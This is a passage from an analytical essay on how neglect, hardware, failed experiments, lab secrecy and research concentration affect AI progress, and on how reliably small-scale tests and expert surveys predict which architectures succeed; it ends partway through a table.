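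Based on these figures, neglect may have delayed small, modestly useful networks by up to two decades, and networks like AlexNet by much less, perhaps several years. LeCun, who kept working on neural networks throughout, also emphasised resources. He told Communications of the ACM that his methods work very well with very fast machines and very large datasets, "and we have just had access to ..."

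The one good argument for a longer delay is that an early success might have attracted money, which would have paid for larger networks and more successes. Something like this happened later. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) finds that the compute used to train notable systems doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning and every 4 to 9 months afterwards. The faster growth came largely from spending, since chips weren't improving nearly that quickly. But assuming that computing per dollar doubles every two years, the same surge in spending ten years earlier would have bought about a thirtieth as much computing, so investors would have had to be far more patient than they were with expert systems.

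### The hardware lottery

The problem was the kind of computing power available as well as the amount. Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The losing idea may be just as good, so the poor results of capsule networks are hard to interpret.

Neural networks consist mostly of huge numbers of simple multiplications that a computer can do at the same time. Ordinary processors carry out a long series of varied instructions one after another, and have to move data back and forth through a narrow connection to memory. That suited symbolic programs much better than neural networks. LISP and Prolog, the languages that AI students had to learn, were also good for logical rules but awkward for neural networks, so neural network researchers mostly wrote their own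 programs in lower-level languages.

Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but there were too few customers to pay for improving them. Computer games happened to solve this problem by creating a mass market for graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

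Deep learning's reliance on graphics chips makes it harder to imagine the field arriving much earlier. More interest in neural networks during the 1970s wouldn't have led millions of people to buy those chips for games. It might have led to better specialized hardware, but a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, and few funders would have paid for that without a product to sell.

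One weakness of the theory is that it can be used to excuse almost any failure. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Logic programming had languages, special computers and a national project designed around it, and it still didn't lead to general AI, so suitable hardware isn't enough to rescue an approach. But hardware can determine whether a good approach gets a fair test, as it did for neural networks.

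### Learning from a history that happened only once

Nobody can observe how the 1970s would have gone if *Perceptrons* had had a different reception, so any estimate of the delay depends on judgement. The famous cases are also a biased sample. Historians write about neural networks because they eventually worked, but hardly anyone writes about the far larger number of approaches that were abandoned for good. A forecaster who knows only the famous cases will greatly overestimate how often rejected ideas turn out to be right.

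The repeated invention of backpropagation is the closest thing to rerunning the field's history. Linnainmaa, Werbos and Rumelhart each arrived at it independently within twelve years, so if any one of them had chosen a different career, the field would probably have lost a few years at most. It took longer for others to notice the method, and 16 years passed between Linnainmaa's thesis and the paper that made it famous. This suggests that an idea may exist well before it shows up in any trend, and that a forecast that counts only the years until somebody thinks of the idea can leave out much of the wait.

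The slow adoption of backpropagation probably did little to delay large networks, because researchers who adopted it in 1970 would still have lacked the computers to train AlexNet. But if researchers now focus so heavily on language models that they overlook an idea that could run on existing chips, each year of neglect could delay its benefits by a full year.

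## What failed experiments and narrow bets cost today

AI companies run far more experiments than earlier researchers could, and most of the computing they pay for never goes into a released model. Some experiments have always failed, though, so a forecast based on the past rate of progress already accounts for failures. Much of the companies' research also explores variations on one approach, the large language model. This concentration may speed up progress while that approach keeps working, and would delay progress only if the approach fell short and nobody had developed another.

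### Where the computing goes

Estimates of a model's cost usually cover only the final training run, which produces the released version. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to final runs. The rest went to smaller trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

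The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so part of it was a projection. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. The top of all three ranges gives $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

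The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) compared the two companies with OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
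| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on a video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12%. The table also measures spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending because chips often sit idle between experiments or while someone fixes a bug.

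OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which includes serving its users, rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. If half of that goes to research and development, and final training runs still take a tenth of that half, OpenAI will spend about $22 billion this year on research and development computing other than final runs.

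The figures are an upper limit on how much companies spend on ideas that don't work, and the true amount could be far lower. They also include spending on successful work, such as trial runs that confirm a design before an expensive final run, and on synthetic data that may end up in the released model.

### What a failure teaches, and who learns it

A failed experiment helps researchers decide where not to look next. How much they learn from it depends on how likely the experiment was to detect a good idea. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being good, and an experiment would detect a good idea 80% of the time. If the experiment fails, the chance that the idea is good falls to about 2%, and researchers can reasonably move on. If the experiment was so small that it would have detected a good idea only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%, and researchers have learned very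 little.

Only people who hear about a failure can learn from it. In the earlier search for one working approach among twelve, the field ran three two-year tests at a time and never repeated one, so it found the answer after five years on average. If three laboratories instead keep their results secret and each tries the twelve approaches in its own random order, the first of them will find the answer after about seven years on average. If all three use the same order, the average is 13 years, the same as for one laboratory working alone.

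Real laboratories are somewhere between those cases. Their researchers have read the same papers and probably find the same ideas promising, so they try them in a similar order. But researchers also change jobs and talk to each other.

AI labs have become more secretive in recent years. Mike Knoop, who runs the ARC Prize with Chollet, complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper contained no technical detail and that Google's Gemini paper was similar. Chollet added that the big labs had tried his ARC puzzles, got bad results and not published them.

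Successes are harder to hide than failures. Denain and Wu list several ways they spread, including rumours, training on the output of a rival's model and learning that something is possible. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A company that copies successes can skip many experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its computing on final training runs. MiniMax may fit that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle whether it holds. Even a company that copies well misses most of what its rivals learned from failure, because a released model gives hints about what worked but almost none about what its makers tried and dropped.

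Some repetition is useful, since a bug may have caused the first failure. Less repetition would bring a forecast forward, but not drastically. If the exponent on compute in Kwa's model is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the number of useful experiments would raise research output by 41%.

### Did OpenAI set the field back?

Chollet thinks the larger delay comes from everyone working on the same thing. In June 2024 he told Patel that OpenAI had "set back progress towards AGI by quite a few years", probably five to ten. He said it had caused leading laboratories to stop publishing their research and started a wave of excitement about language models that "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He saw language models as an off-ramp on the way to AGI, so he thought the money and people they attracted were going to the wrong place. He said that perhaps a thousand times fewer people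 worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, but progress was faster because they explored more directions.

TechRadar made the remark a quote of the day in October 2026 (Afifi-Sabet), but Chollet's recent statements are more optimistic about dates. On the Lightcone podcast in March 2026, he predicted AGI by about 2030, according to Summify's *François Chollet*. He gave his own company's approach a 10–15% chance of success. He also suggested that investors could get comparable breakthroughs by putting as much money into neglected methods, such as genetic algorithms, which improve programs through random variation and selection.

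The two predictions are hard to reconcile. If AGI arrives in 2030 and OpenAI delayed it by five to ten years, it would otherwise have arrived between 2020 and 2025. A smaller field with much less computing power seems unlikely to have built it by then. Chollet may no longer hold the earlier view, or he may have meant it loosely.

Results on his own tests have also supported the off-ramp argument less than he expected. In 2024 he said that beating ARC would take new ideas, and Knoop expected it to take years. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the second version of the test in December 2026. The best scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an openly available language model and four graphics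 chips. On the third version, where an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, Frieder's best entry scored 75.56%. It learned each game only through its context and its own notes.

Chollet can claim part of the credit, because Frieder's agents solve the second version's puzzles by writing and testing short programs, much as Chollet had recommended. But this method came out of language model research, which he had called a detour.

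The other reply to Chollet is that the boom paid for things any successor can use. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and estimates that the leading developers use less than half the world's AI computing power. Chollet's own figures support this reply. If a thousand times as many people work on AI as in 2015, and only 1% of them work on something other than language models, that 1% is still ten times the size of the whole field in 2015.

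Not all of this would transfer to a successor. It might run badly on chips designed for today's models, as happened to other ideas in Hooker's hardware lottery, and researchers who have spent five years on language models may be slow to see their flaws. Still, the history of neural networks suggests that a shortage of computing power held back large networks more than neglect did. If the same is true of whatever comes next, the boom has probably helped more than it has hurt.

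### Has AI research narrowed?

Chollet's complaint assumes that researchers explore fewer directions than they used to. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tested this in *A narrowing of AI research?* by sorting the abstracts of AI papers on a large preprint server into 557 topics, based on their wording. They measured in three ways how varied the topics were. One measure takes each pair of topics, multiplies their two shares of the papers together and by the distance between the topics, and adds up the results. For two unrelated topics with equal shares and a distance of 1, the total is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If one of them grows to 90% of the papers, the total falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09.

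By two of the three measures, variety rose strongly from 2012 until 2017 and then levelled off. The third measure, which ignores how many papers each topic has, levelled off at a different time. The main result is therefore a plateau rather than a clear decline. But 60% of all the papers appeared after 2018, so the field was adding people very fast without becoming more varied.

Klinger and colleagues also found that research involving companies was less varied than other research in samples of 1,000 papers each. When they adjusted for how many papers each organisation published, the difference was statistically clear in only a few versions of the analysis. Some of the organisations with the least varied research were universities, including MIT and Stanford, though the margins of error were wide.

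Counting topics can miss the kind of narrowing Chollet has in mind, because researchers can study more topics while using fewer methods. For example, they might apply the same type of network to medical scans, traffic and protein structures.

According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), the number of papers on large language models at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, rose from 5 in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, to 447 in 2025. Across all the conferences studied, language models overtook reinforcement learning as the most common topic in 2024. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that computer science papers became more alike as researchers gathered around deep learning and generative AI, while the variety of papers in physics and mathematics stayed about the same. *The AI research space shapes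 country academic performance* (2026) also suggests that deep learning may be overshadowing other topics.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares papers from 2022–2024 with those from 2019–2021. Seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in computer vision, such as image generation and the reconstruction of three-dimensional scenes. The five topics that shrank most were all in machine learning itself, including classical statistical inference and the training of deep networks. This is worrying for anyone who thinks the idea missing for transformative AI is a new way of learning, although some of this work may have moved into companies that don't publish it.

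Published AI research has become more concentrated since 2022, and the earlier evidence weakly suggests the same trend. It is much less clear whether the total amount of unusual research has fallen, because a smaller share of a far larger field can still mean more people doing it.

### Where the tenth team should go

If one approach is much more promising than the others, most researchers should work on it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members between a likely method and an unlikely one. His answer depends on how much one more person would add to each method, which can be very different from how promising the method looks.

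Suppose there is a 60% chance that approach A can work and, independently, a 10% chance that approach B can. If an approach can work, each team that tries it has a 30% chance of succeeding, regardless of whether other teams succeed. With n teams on A, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ). The table shows how much the next team adds to the overall chance of success if all the earlier teams are on A.

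| Team | Added if it joins A | Added if it starts on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 5th | 4.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 8th | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 9th | 1.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 10th | 0.7 points | 1.3 points |

The first eight teams should all choose A. A tenth team would add nearly twice as much on B as it would on A, even though B is one-sixth as likely to work, because nine teams have already tried most of A's ideas. If secrecy leads the teams on A to repeat one another's experiments, a tenth team there adds even less, which strengthens the case for B.

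The conclusion changes if B needs several teams before it has any chance, for instance because someone must first build new software or chips. If B needs three teams, moving three of the ten from A would lose about 3.2 points and gain about 3.0, so the community should keep all ten on A. Many alternatives to language models may be in this position. A small company can test an idea cheaply but may be unable to find out whether it works at scale.

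Kitcher also noticed that scientists who want credit divide themselves between methods better than scientists who only want to back the right method. Those who only want to back the right method would all choose A, however crowded it was, while a team that wants to be first has to consider its rivals. The tenth team on A would have about a 5.8% chance of being first, since ten equal teams share a 58% chance of success, compared with a 3% chance on B. It would therefore still join A, and would prefer B only if A already had about nineteen teams. But if a success on B brought twice the reward, the tenth team would choose B.

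Economists have reached similar conclusions. Klinger and colleagues review several models in which researchers crowd into the dominant technology because nobody can capture the full benefit of maintaining an alternative. In one, companies race towards whatever pays soonest, even when another line of research would be worth more later. Tworek and Anil describe the same pressure in ITBear's *离开大厂后，两位大模型核心人物押注新架构，探索AGI新可能*. They say leading laboratories compete on how quickly they release models, so a study of a new architecture that might take a year and produce nothing gets lower priority. Smaller laboratories then follow the leaders. Tworek and Anil were explaining why they started a company to do that work, but their account fits the models well.

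A less promising approach can also be useful when combined with a leading one. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in the second version of ARC, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the best neural system of 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. That is higher than the 24.03% that won the 2025 competition, though the two scores may come from different hidden puzzles. But it is far below the 91.25% that won in 2026, so the result is better evidence that neglected methods can improve leading systems than that they will catch up with them.

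### How much money the alternatives have

Investors offer large rewards to people who choose B, and researchers can join Sutskever's SSI or the companies founded by LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Tworek. But the $7 billion that SSI has raised would pay for about seven weeks of OpenAI's planned computing in 2026. SSI and ten more laboratories with $1 billion each would together have about a third of what OpenAI plans to spend on computing this year, and their money would have to last beyond this year.

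By the logic of the tenth team, the alternatives need only enough funding to show whether they deserve more, rather than an equal share. For many ideas, a few hundred million dollars may be enough. The next stage is harder, because a promising result needs a large training run and the companies that could afford one are busy with their next language model.

The effect of concentrating research on language models on a timeline depends on how likely it is that an idea is missing. Suppose this concentration halves the rate at which researchers would find one missing idea, from 0.1 a year to 0.05. Someone who is sure the idea is missing should double the median wait, from about 7 years to 14. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that nothing is missing should lower the chance of having every necessary idea within five years from 70% to 61%. The second forecaster should also allow for an earlier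 date, because the extra teams working on language models speed up progress if those models are enough.

### When sharing makes everyone give up

The philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) shows why it could backfire if laboratories published everything to reduce both losses. Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. In each round, every scientist used the method that looked better to them, saw the results of certain colleagues and updated their opinion. When everyone saw everyone's results, the group agreed sooner but was more likely to agree on the worse method. A run of bad luck could persuade them all to drop the better one, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have changed their minds.

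In a simplified version of the trade-off, an old method succeeds half the time, and five teams each try a new method five times. Each team drops the new method if it succeeds in fewer than half of the trials that team knows about.

| | Teams share all 25 results | Each team sees only its own 5 |
|---|---|---|
| New method is better (succeeds 60% of the time): all five drop it | 15% | 0.3% |
| New method is worse (succeeds 40% of the time): at least one keeps it | 15% | 85% |

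When teams keep their results private, a good method is almost certain to survive, because at least one team will probably have been lucky enough to continue with it. The drawback is that some team usually continues with a bad method too.

Zollman's main example is the stomach ulcer. Some doctors had suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but in 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right. The reception of *Perceptrons* similarly discouraged research into networks with more layers.

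Stubbornness can keep scientists from abandoning an idea too early, as can not knowing each other's results. In Zollman's simulations, scientists who began with strong opinions kept using both methods long enough to test them properly, even when they shared all their results. LeCun's decades of work on neural networks are a good example of this stubbornness. But scientists who are stubborn and also share little may take far too long to agree.

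*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that sharing results does harm only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data or a small difference between the methods. Many AI experiments aren't hard in this way, because a large improvement is obvious to anyone who tries it. Scale-dependent innovations are more vulnerable to this harm, because few people can afford experiments large enough to reveal their value.

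Fixing one of Chollet's two complaints could therefore worsen the other. More open publication would have reduced repeated failures, but in Zollman's model it could also have made researchers converge even faster. Today's laboratories seem to have some of the disadvantages of both openness and secrecy. They can all see which products succeed, which draws them towards the same approach, but they hide the failures that could have saved their rivals time. Publishing failed experiments, along with the scale at which they failed, would help others avoid repeating them and give readers less reason to treat a small-scale failure as conclusive.

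## How researchers judge whether an approach is promising

Training every new idea at full size would cost too much, so researchers test ideas in small models and predict how they would perform in large ones. A wrong prediction can waste an expensive training run or lead a field to abandon an idea it needed. Researchers can't test ideas that nobody has had yet, so forecasters also rely on expert opinion.

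### Comparing scaling laws

Researchers usually train each candidate at several sizes, fit a scaling law to its results, and extrapolate to the size they care about. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), for example, trained models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on five compute budgets, the largest being 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about 50,000 times as much compute, so the extrapolation can extend far beyond the tested range.

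In the simple scaling law from earlier, the error that training can remove is A × C⁻ᵇ. A method with a low A does well in small runs, and one with a high b improves faster as runs grow. The table compares two hypothetical methods. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the new method has a higher error than the old one (2.4 versus 2.0), but it also has a higher b (0.07 versus 0.05).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Error, old method | Error, new method |
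|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| 10²² | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Most researchers would drop the new method after a small test, because it needs 13.5 times as much compute to match the old method's smallest run. But the old method would need 41 times as much compute to match the new method's largest run. Small tests can also make a method that scales poorly look promising. If the method in the last column were the established one, its rival would look like an exciting discovery until somebody trained a large model with it.

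A researcher with only the results at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP could still calculate that the curves cross at about 9 × 10²¹. But if the new method's two results were each wrong by 1%, in opposite directions, the calculated crossing could be as low as 3 × 10²¹ or as high as 6 × 10²². The fits in *Complex KDA* (2026), a study of alternatives to standard attention, have a similar weakness. They predicted the largest run's result well, but the exponents shifted when the researchers changed their estimate of the error that no amount of training can remove.

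### Architectures that change places

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. One was the Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search that started with the ordinary transformer and kept the variations that worked best. The table gives each model's loss and its score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

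| Size | Loss, transformer | Loss, Evolved | Score, transformer | Score, Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer did slightly better than the transformer at the smallest size and clearly worse at the largest, even though it used more computation there. The Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less computation, did worse. Its loss fell by about 3% between the base and large sizes, compared with 8% for the transformer. Tay and colleagues advised caution about committing an expensive training run to any design that changes attention drastically.

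Slopes can also mislead. Tay and colleagues found that the loss of the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, improved with compute at less than half the transformer's rate (a slope of 0.23 against 0.54), yet mixture-of-experts designs have since become standard in large open models. They warned that they had scaled up their largest Switch model badly. A line through the other four Switch results in their main table has a slope of about 0.50, close to the transformer's, so that one model was enough to make the design look as if it scaled poorly.

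Rankings also change with the amount of data. *PhysicsBench* (2026) compares models on seven engineering tasks, and in six of them the best model depends on how much data is used for training.

### How much tuning a fair test needs

Every training run depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small tests have a bad reputation mainly because of poor settings. They trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and found an accurate scaling law when they tried 256 combinations of settings at each size, but none when they tried only four.

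Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. A new method can easily perform worse than an old one simply because researchers have spent years finding good settings for the old one.

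Small models can be tuned thoroughly because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues used this to revisit whether a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal numbers within a stable range, should come before or after each main computation. The field took nearly three years to settle on putting them before, and Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer using models with no more than 134 million parameters. But when they extended the curves far beyond those sizes, putting the layers after eventually gave better results unless they assumed that both designs had the same minimum error. They recommend trusting the curves only near the sizes tested.

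Their method also works only for comparing models trained on the same data, because the relationship between a model's loss and its abilities no longer holds when the data changes. This is a serious limitation if better data has driven much of recent progress. Testing abilities directly doesn't fully solve the problem, since *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that on some benchmarks only models trained with a lot of compute do better than guessing.

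### How often improvements survive a retest

People who announce an improvement have usually tested it in their own code with settings they chose. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of dozens of published changes to the transformer, all rebuilt in a single codebase at Google and each tried in a model of about 223 million parameters. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been invented in that same codebase.

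One explanation is that the other changes needed different settings, but Narang and colleagues deliberately kept the settings fixed. They tested this explanation on one disappointing design by trying 25 variations, and 23 still did worse than the ordinary transformer. The team may also have implemented some changes incorrectly, but the inventors of six techniques checked the team's versions and approved them.

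Several of the changes that passed are now common in large language models, including mixture-of-experts layers, a calculation called SwiGLU and a simpler way of keeping numbers stable. So researchers can identify lasting improvements by testing changes fairly in a small model.

Optimisers have a similar record of inflated claims. Inventors of rivals to AdamW, the usual optimiser, have claimed that theirs train models 1.4 times as fast (Soap), twice as fast (Muon, Mars and Sophia) or three times as fast (Dion). *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals, all carefully tuned. The best rivals were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. Mars and similar methods averaged less than 1.2 times as fast even in the smaller models.

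Much of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many of the earlier papers had used the same AdamW settings, and changing only the learning rate made it up to twice as fast. The best optimizer also depended on the amount of training text. Muon was ahead at the usual amount per parameter, but Soap and another optimizer did better at eight times that amount.

The speed-up shrinks as models get larger, unlike the transformer's lead over the LSTM, which grew. If it kept shrinking along a straight line through the two results, it would disappear at about 3 billion parameters. Yet Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its far larger Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, so either the speed-up stops shrinking or the company valued something else about Muon.

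Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated Narang's exercise at Tencent, testing 19 mostly newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times to measure how much its scores varied by chance. Testing that many changes by the usual statistical standard would give a 62% chance of at least one false success, so they used a stricter one. Two changes passed, but one of them then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

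Seven changes that had looked at least slightly helpful in the earlier test also improved the 3-billion-parameter model, but their ranking changed, and the former leader came sixth. Zhao and colleagues compared all seven with a single run of the ordinary model, so if that run happened to perform poorly, all seven measured gains are too high. Still, the earlier test was better at identifying helpful changes than at ranking them.

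An independent retest can roughly double the chance that a promising result is real. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one idea in ten is good, and a typical published test passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 ideas, 8 good ones and 18 bad ones pass, so a promising result has a 31% chance of being real. If the idea also passes an independent test of the same quality by another team, the chance rises to 64%.

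### Testing two architectures from 2026

In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer takes as input. As the total grows, the contributions of earlier layers become harder to pick out. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers who work on the Kimi models, replaces the total with a weighted average. Each layer learns how heavily to weight each earlier output, and the weights change with the text.

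*Attention Residuals* reports a consistent gain from its new design across model sizes and describes using the design in a model with 48 billion parameters. A blog post of the same name gives the fitted curves, with an exponent of 0.057 for the ordinary transformer and 0.058 for the main version of the new design. The ordinary transformer needed 1.25 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Since the exponents are nearly equal, the new design should help about as much in a large run as in a small one.

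Other teams have since tried it. Zhao and colleagues included it in their retest, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tested it for its own language model. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) proposed a rival version. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed an extension, MSAR, which gives each layer four different views of the earlier outputs instead of one.

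| Tested by | Parameters | Result compared with an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.2 and 3 billion | Average score 6.1 and 6.7 points lower |
| *Delta Attention Residuals* | 8 billion | Loss about 0.06 higher |
| *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* | 5 to 15 billion | Loss about 0.017 lower, several scores 3 to 5 points higher |
| Qin and colleagues | 18 and 28 billion | Average score 4.3 and 4.8 points higher |

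The idea probably works. Zhao and colleagues found that it raised the loss by 13%, but an increase that large seems more likely to come from a clash with their fixed settings or a difference in the code than from a flaw in the idea. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Delta Attention Residuals* was trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of what the Chinchilla rule recommends. Qin and colleagues had a reason to make the original design look weak beside their own, and they still found it better than the ordinary transformer. But anyone who had read only the two reports of failure would have had good reason to drop the idea.

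Qin and colleagues also compared the designs' scaling laws, using models of four sizes. On average, an ordinary transformer needed 1.58 times as much compute to match MSAR, and 1.35 times as much to match the original attention residuals. MSAR had the lowest loss at every size and scored highest on all 12 benchmarks at the two larger sizes, while adding only 0.5% to the training compute of the largest model. However, the fit assumes that every design has the same minimum error, and a similar assumption determined the result at the largest scales in Lourie and colleagues' comparison. The average also doesn't show whether the gain grows with scale. If a 1.58-fold gain held in the largest AI models and compute grew 2.6-fold a year, a forecast would move almost six months earlier. Given how other claims have fared, other teams would probably see a smaller gain.

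Much less evidence of this kind exists for more radical designs. In August 2026 Pathway, the company run by Stamirowska, presented a model that reasons without putting its steps into words (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, *BDH-CQ*, 2026). It solved 29.5% of the public puzzles in the first version of ARC for $0.0007 each. By Pathway's calculation, a small OpenAI model that scored 34.2% cost about 11 times as much. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported that the researchers think Pathway's model signals the start of a "post-transformer" era.

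Evaluators from outside the company reproduced the score, so the result seems sound. But Pathway trained the model on puzzles like those in the test, whereas OpenAI's model is a general one. Engdahl and colleagues reported a single size, 150 million parameters, and kept the training recipe secret. Nobody can estimate from one size how performance changes with scale, and other laboratories can't repeat the training, so the result provides very little evidence about whether the design would do well at a thousand times the size.

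### What surveys of experts found

For a report published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked AI researchers how likely scaling up current approaches was to produce AGI. Most (76%) thought this unlikely or very unlikely. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom about two-thirds worked in universities and just over half lived in North America.

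This is good evidence that doubts about scaling went well beyond a few famous critics, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. "Current approaches" could mean only larger models, or also reasoning training and everything else laboratories were already doing. Someone could also agree with the majority and still expect AGI soon, as Tworek does. University researchers can rarely train the largest models, and many work on alternatives, so they may underestimate scaling, while people at the leading companies have an incentive to overestimate it.

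AI Impacts has run larger surveys, which ask about dates rather than methods. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. The 2023 survey asked other researchers when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. Since the two questions are so similar, the 69-year gap suggests that most respondents had no settled forecast.

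### Past predictions about methods

Experts have made accurate predictions when they extended a curve for a single method. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, according to the company's technical report on the model.

Researchers have been much worse at judging what a method can't do. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a collection of competition problems. They calculated that, on existing trends, a language model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to solve 40% of them, and concluded that the field would probably need new algorithms. In June 2022 Google's Minerva solved 50% with 540 billion parameters, about 10²³ times fewer. Minerva had trained on a large amount of mathematical text, wrote out its steps, and chose the most common of many answers. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore partly right that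 scale alone wouldn't be enough, but the other improvements took only about a year.

LeCun's record shows how hard it is to choose which expert to trust. He was right about neural networks through decades when most of the field had given up on them, but he later wrongly claimed that a language model couldn't learn that an object on a table moves with the table. Enthusiasts have also been wrong. Lenat expected Cyc to start teaching itself, and Tworek thought in 2024 that AGI might arrive the following year. These well-known cases don't show how often experts are right, because people remember dramatic mistakes better than dull successes.

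### Studies of foresight about research

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured this more systematically in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, described each idea without its results, and asked human experts and language models which had done better on a set of benchmarks. In language processing, the experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. A language model that the team trained for the task and connected to a paper search tool got 64.4% of the same questions right. General-purpose models of the time, such as o3, did no better than guessing on the full test.

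The experts did poorly, but both ideas in each pair had been good enough for someone to build and publish. They might do much better at separating reasonable ideas from hopeless ones, which is a large part of choosing research. They also had to judge from short descriptions, often of work outside their own speciality. More recent studies have found that language models choose the better idea more often than chance, according to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026).

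Chenglei Si and colleagues tested foresight by having researchers carry out ideas that reviewers had already rated. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each received a random idea, written by either an expert or a language model, and spent about 100 hours or more on it. Reviewers then rated the finished projects on the same 1-to-10 scales. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes in ratings.

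| Rating | Change, AI's ideas | Change, experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
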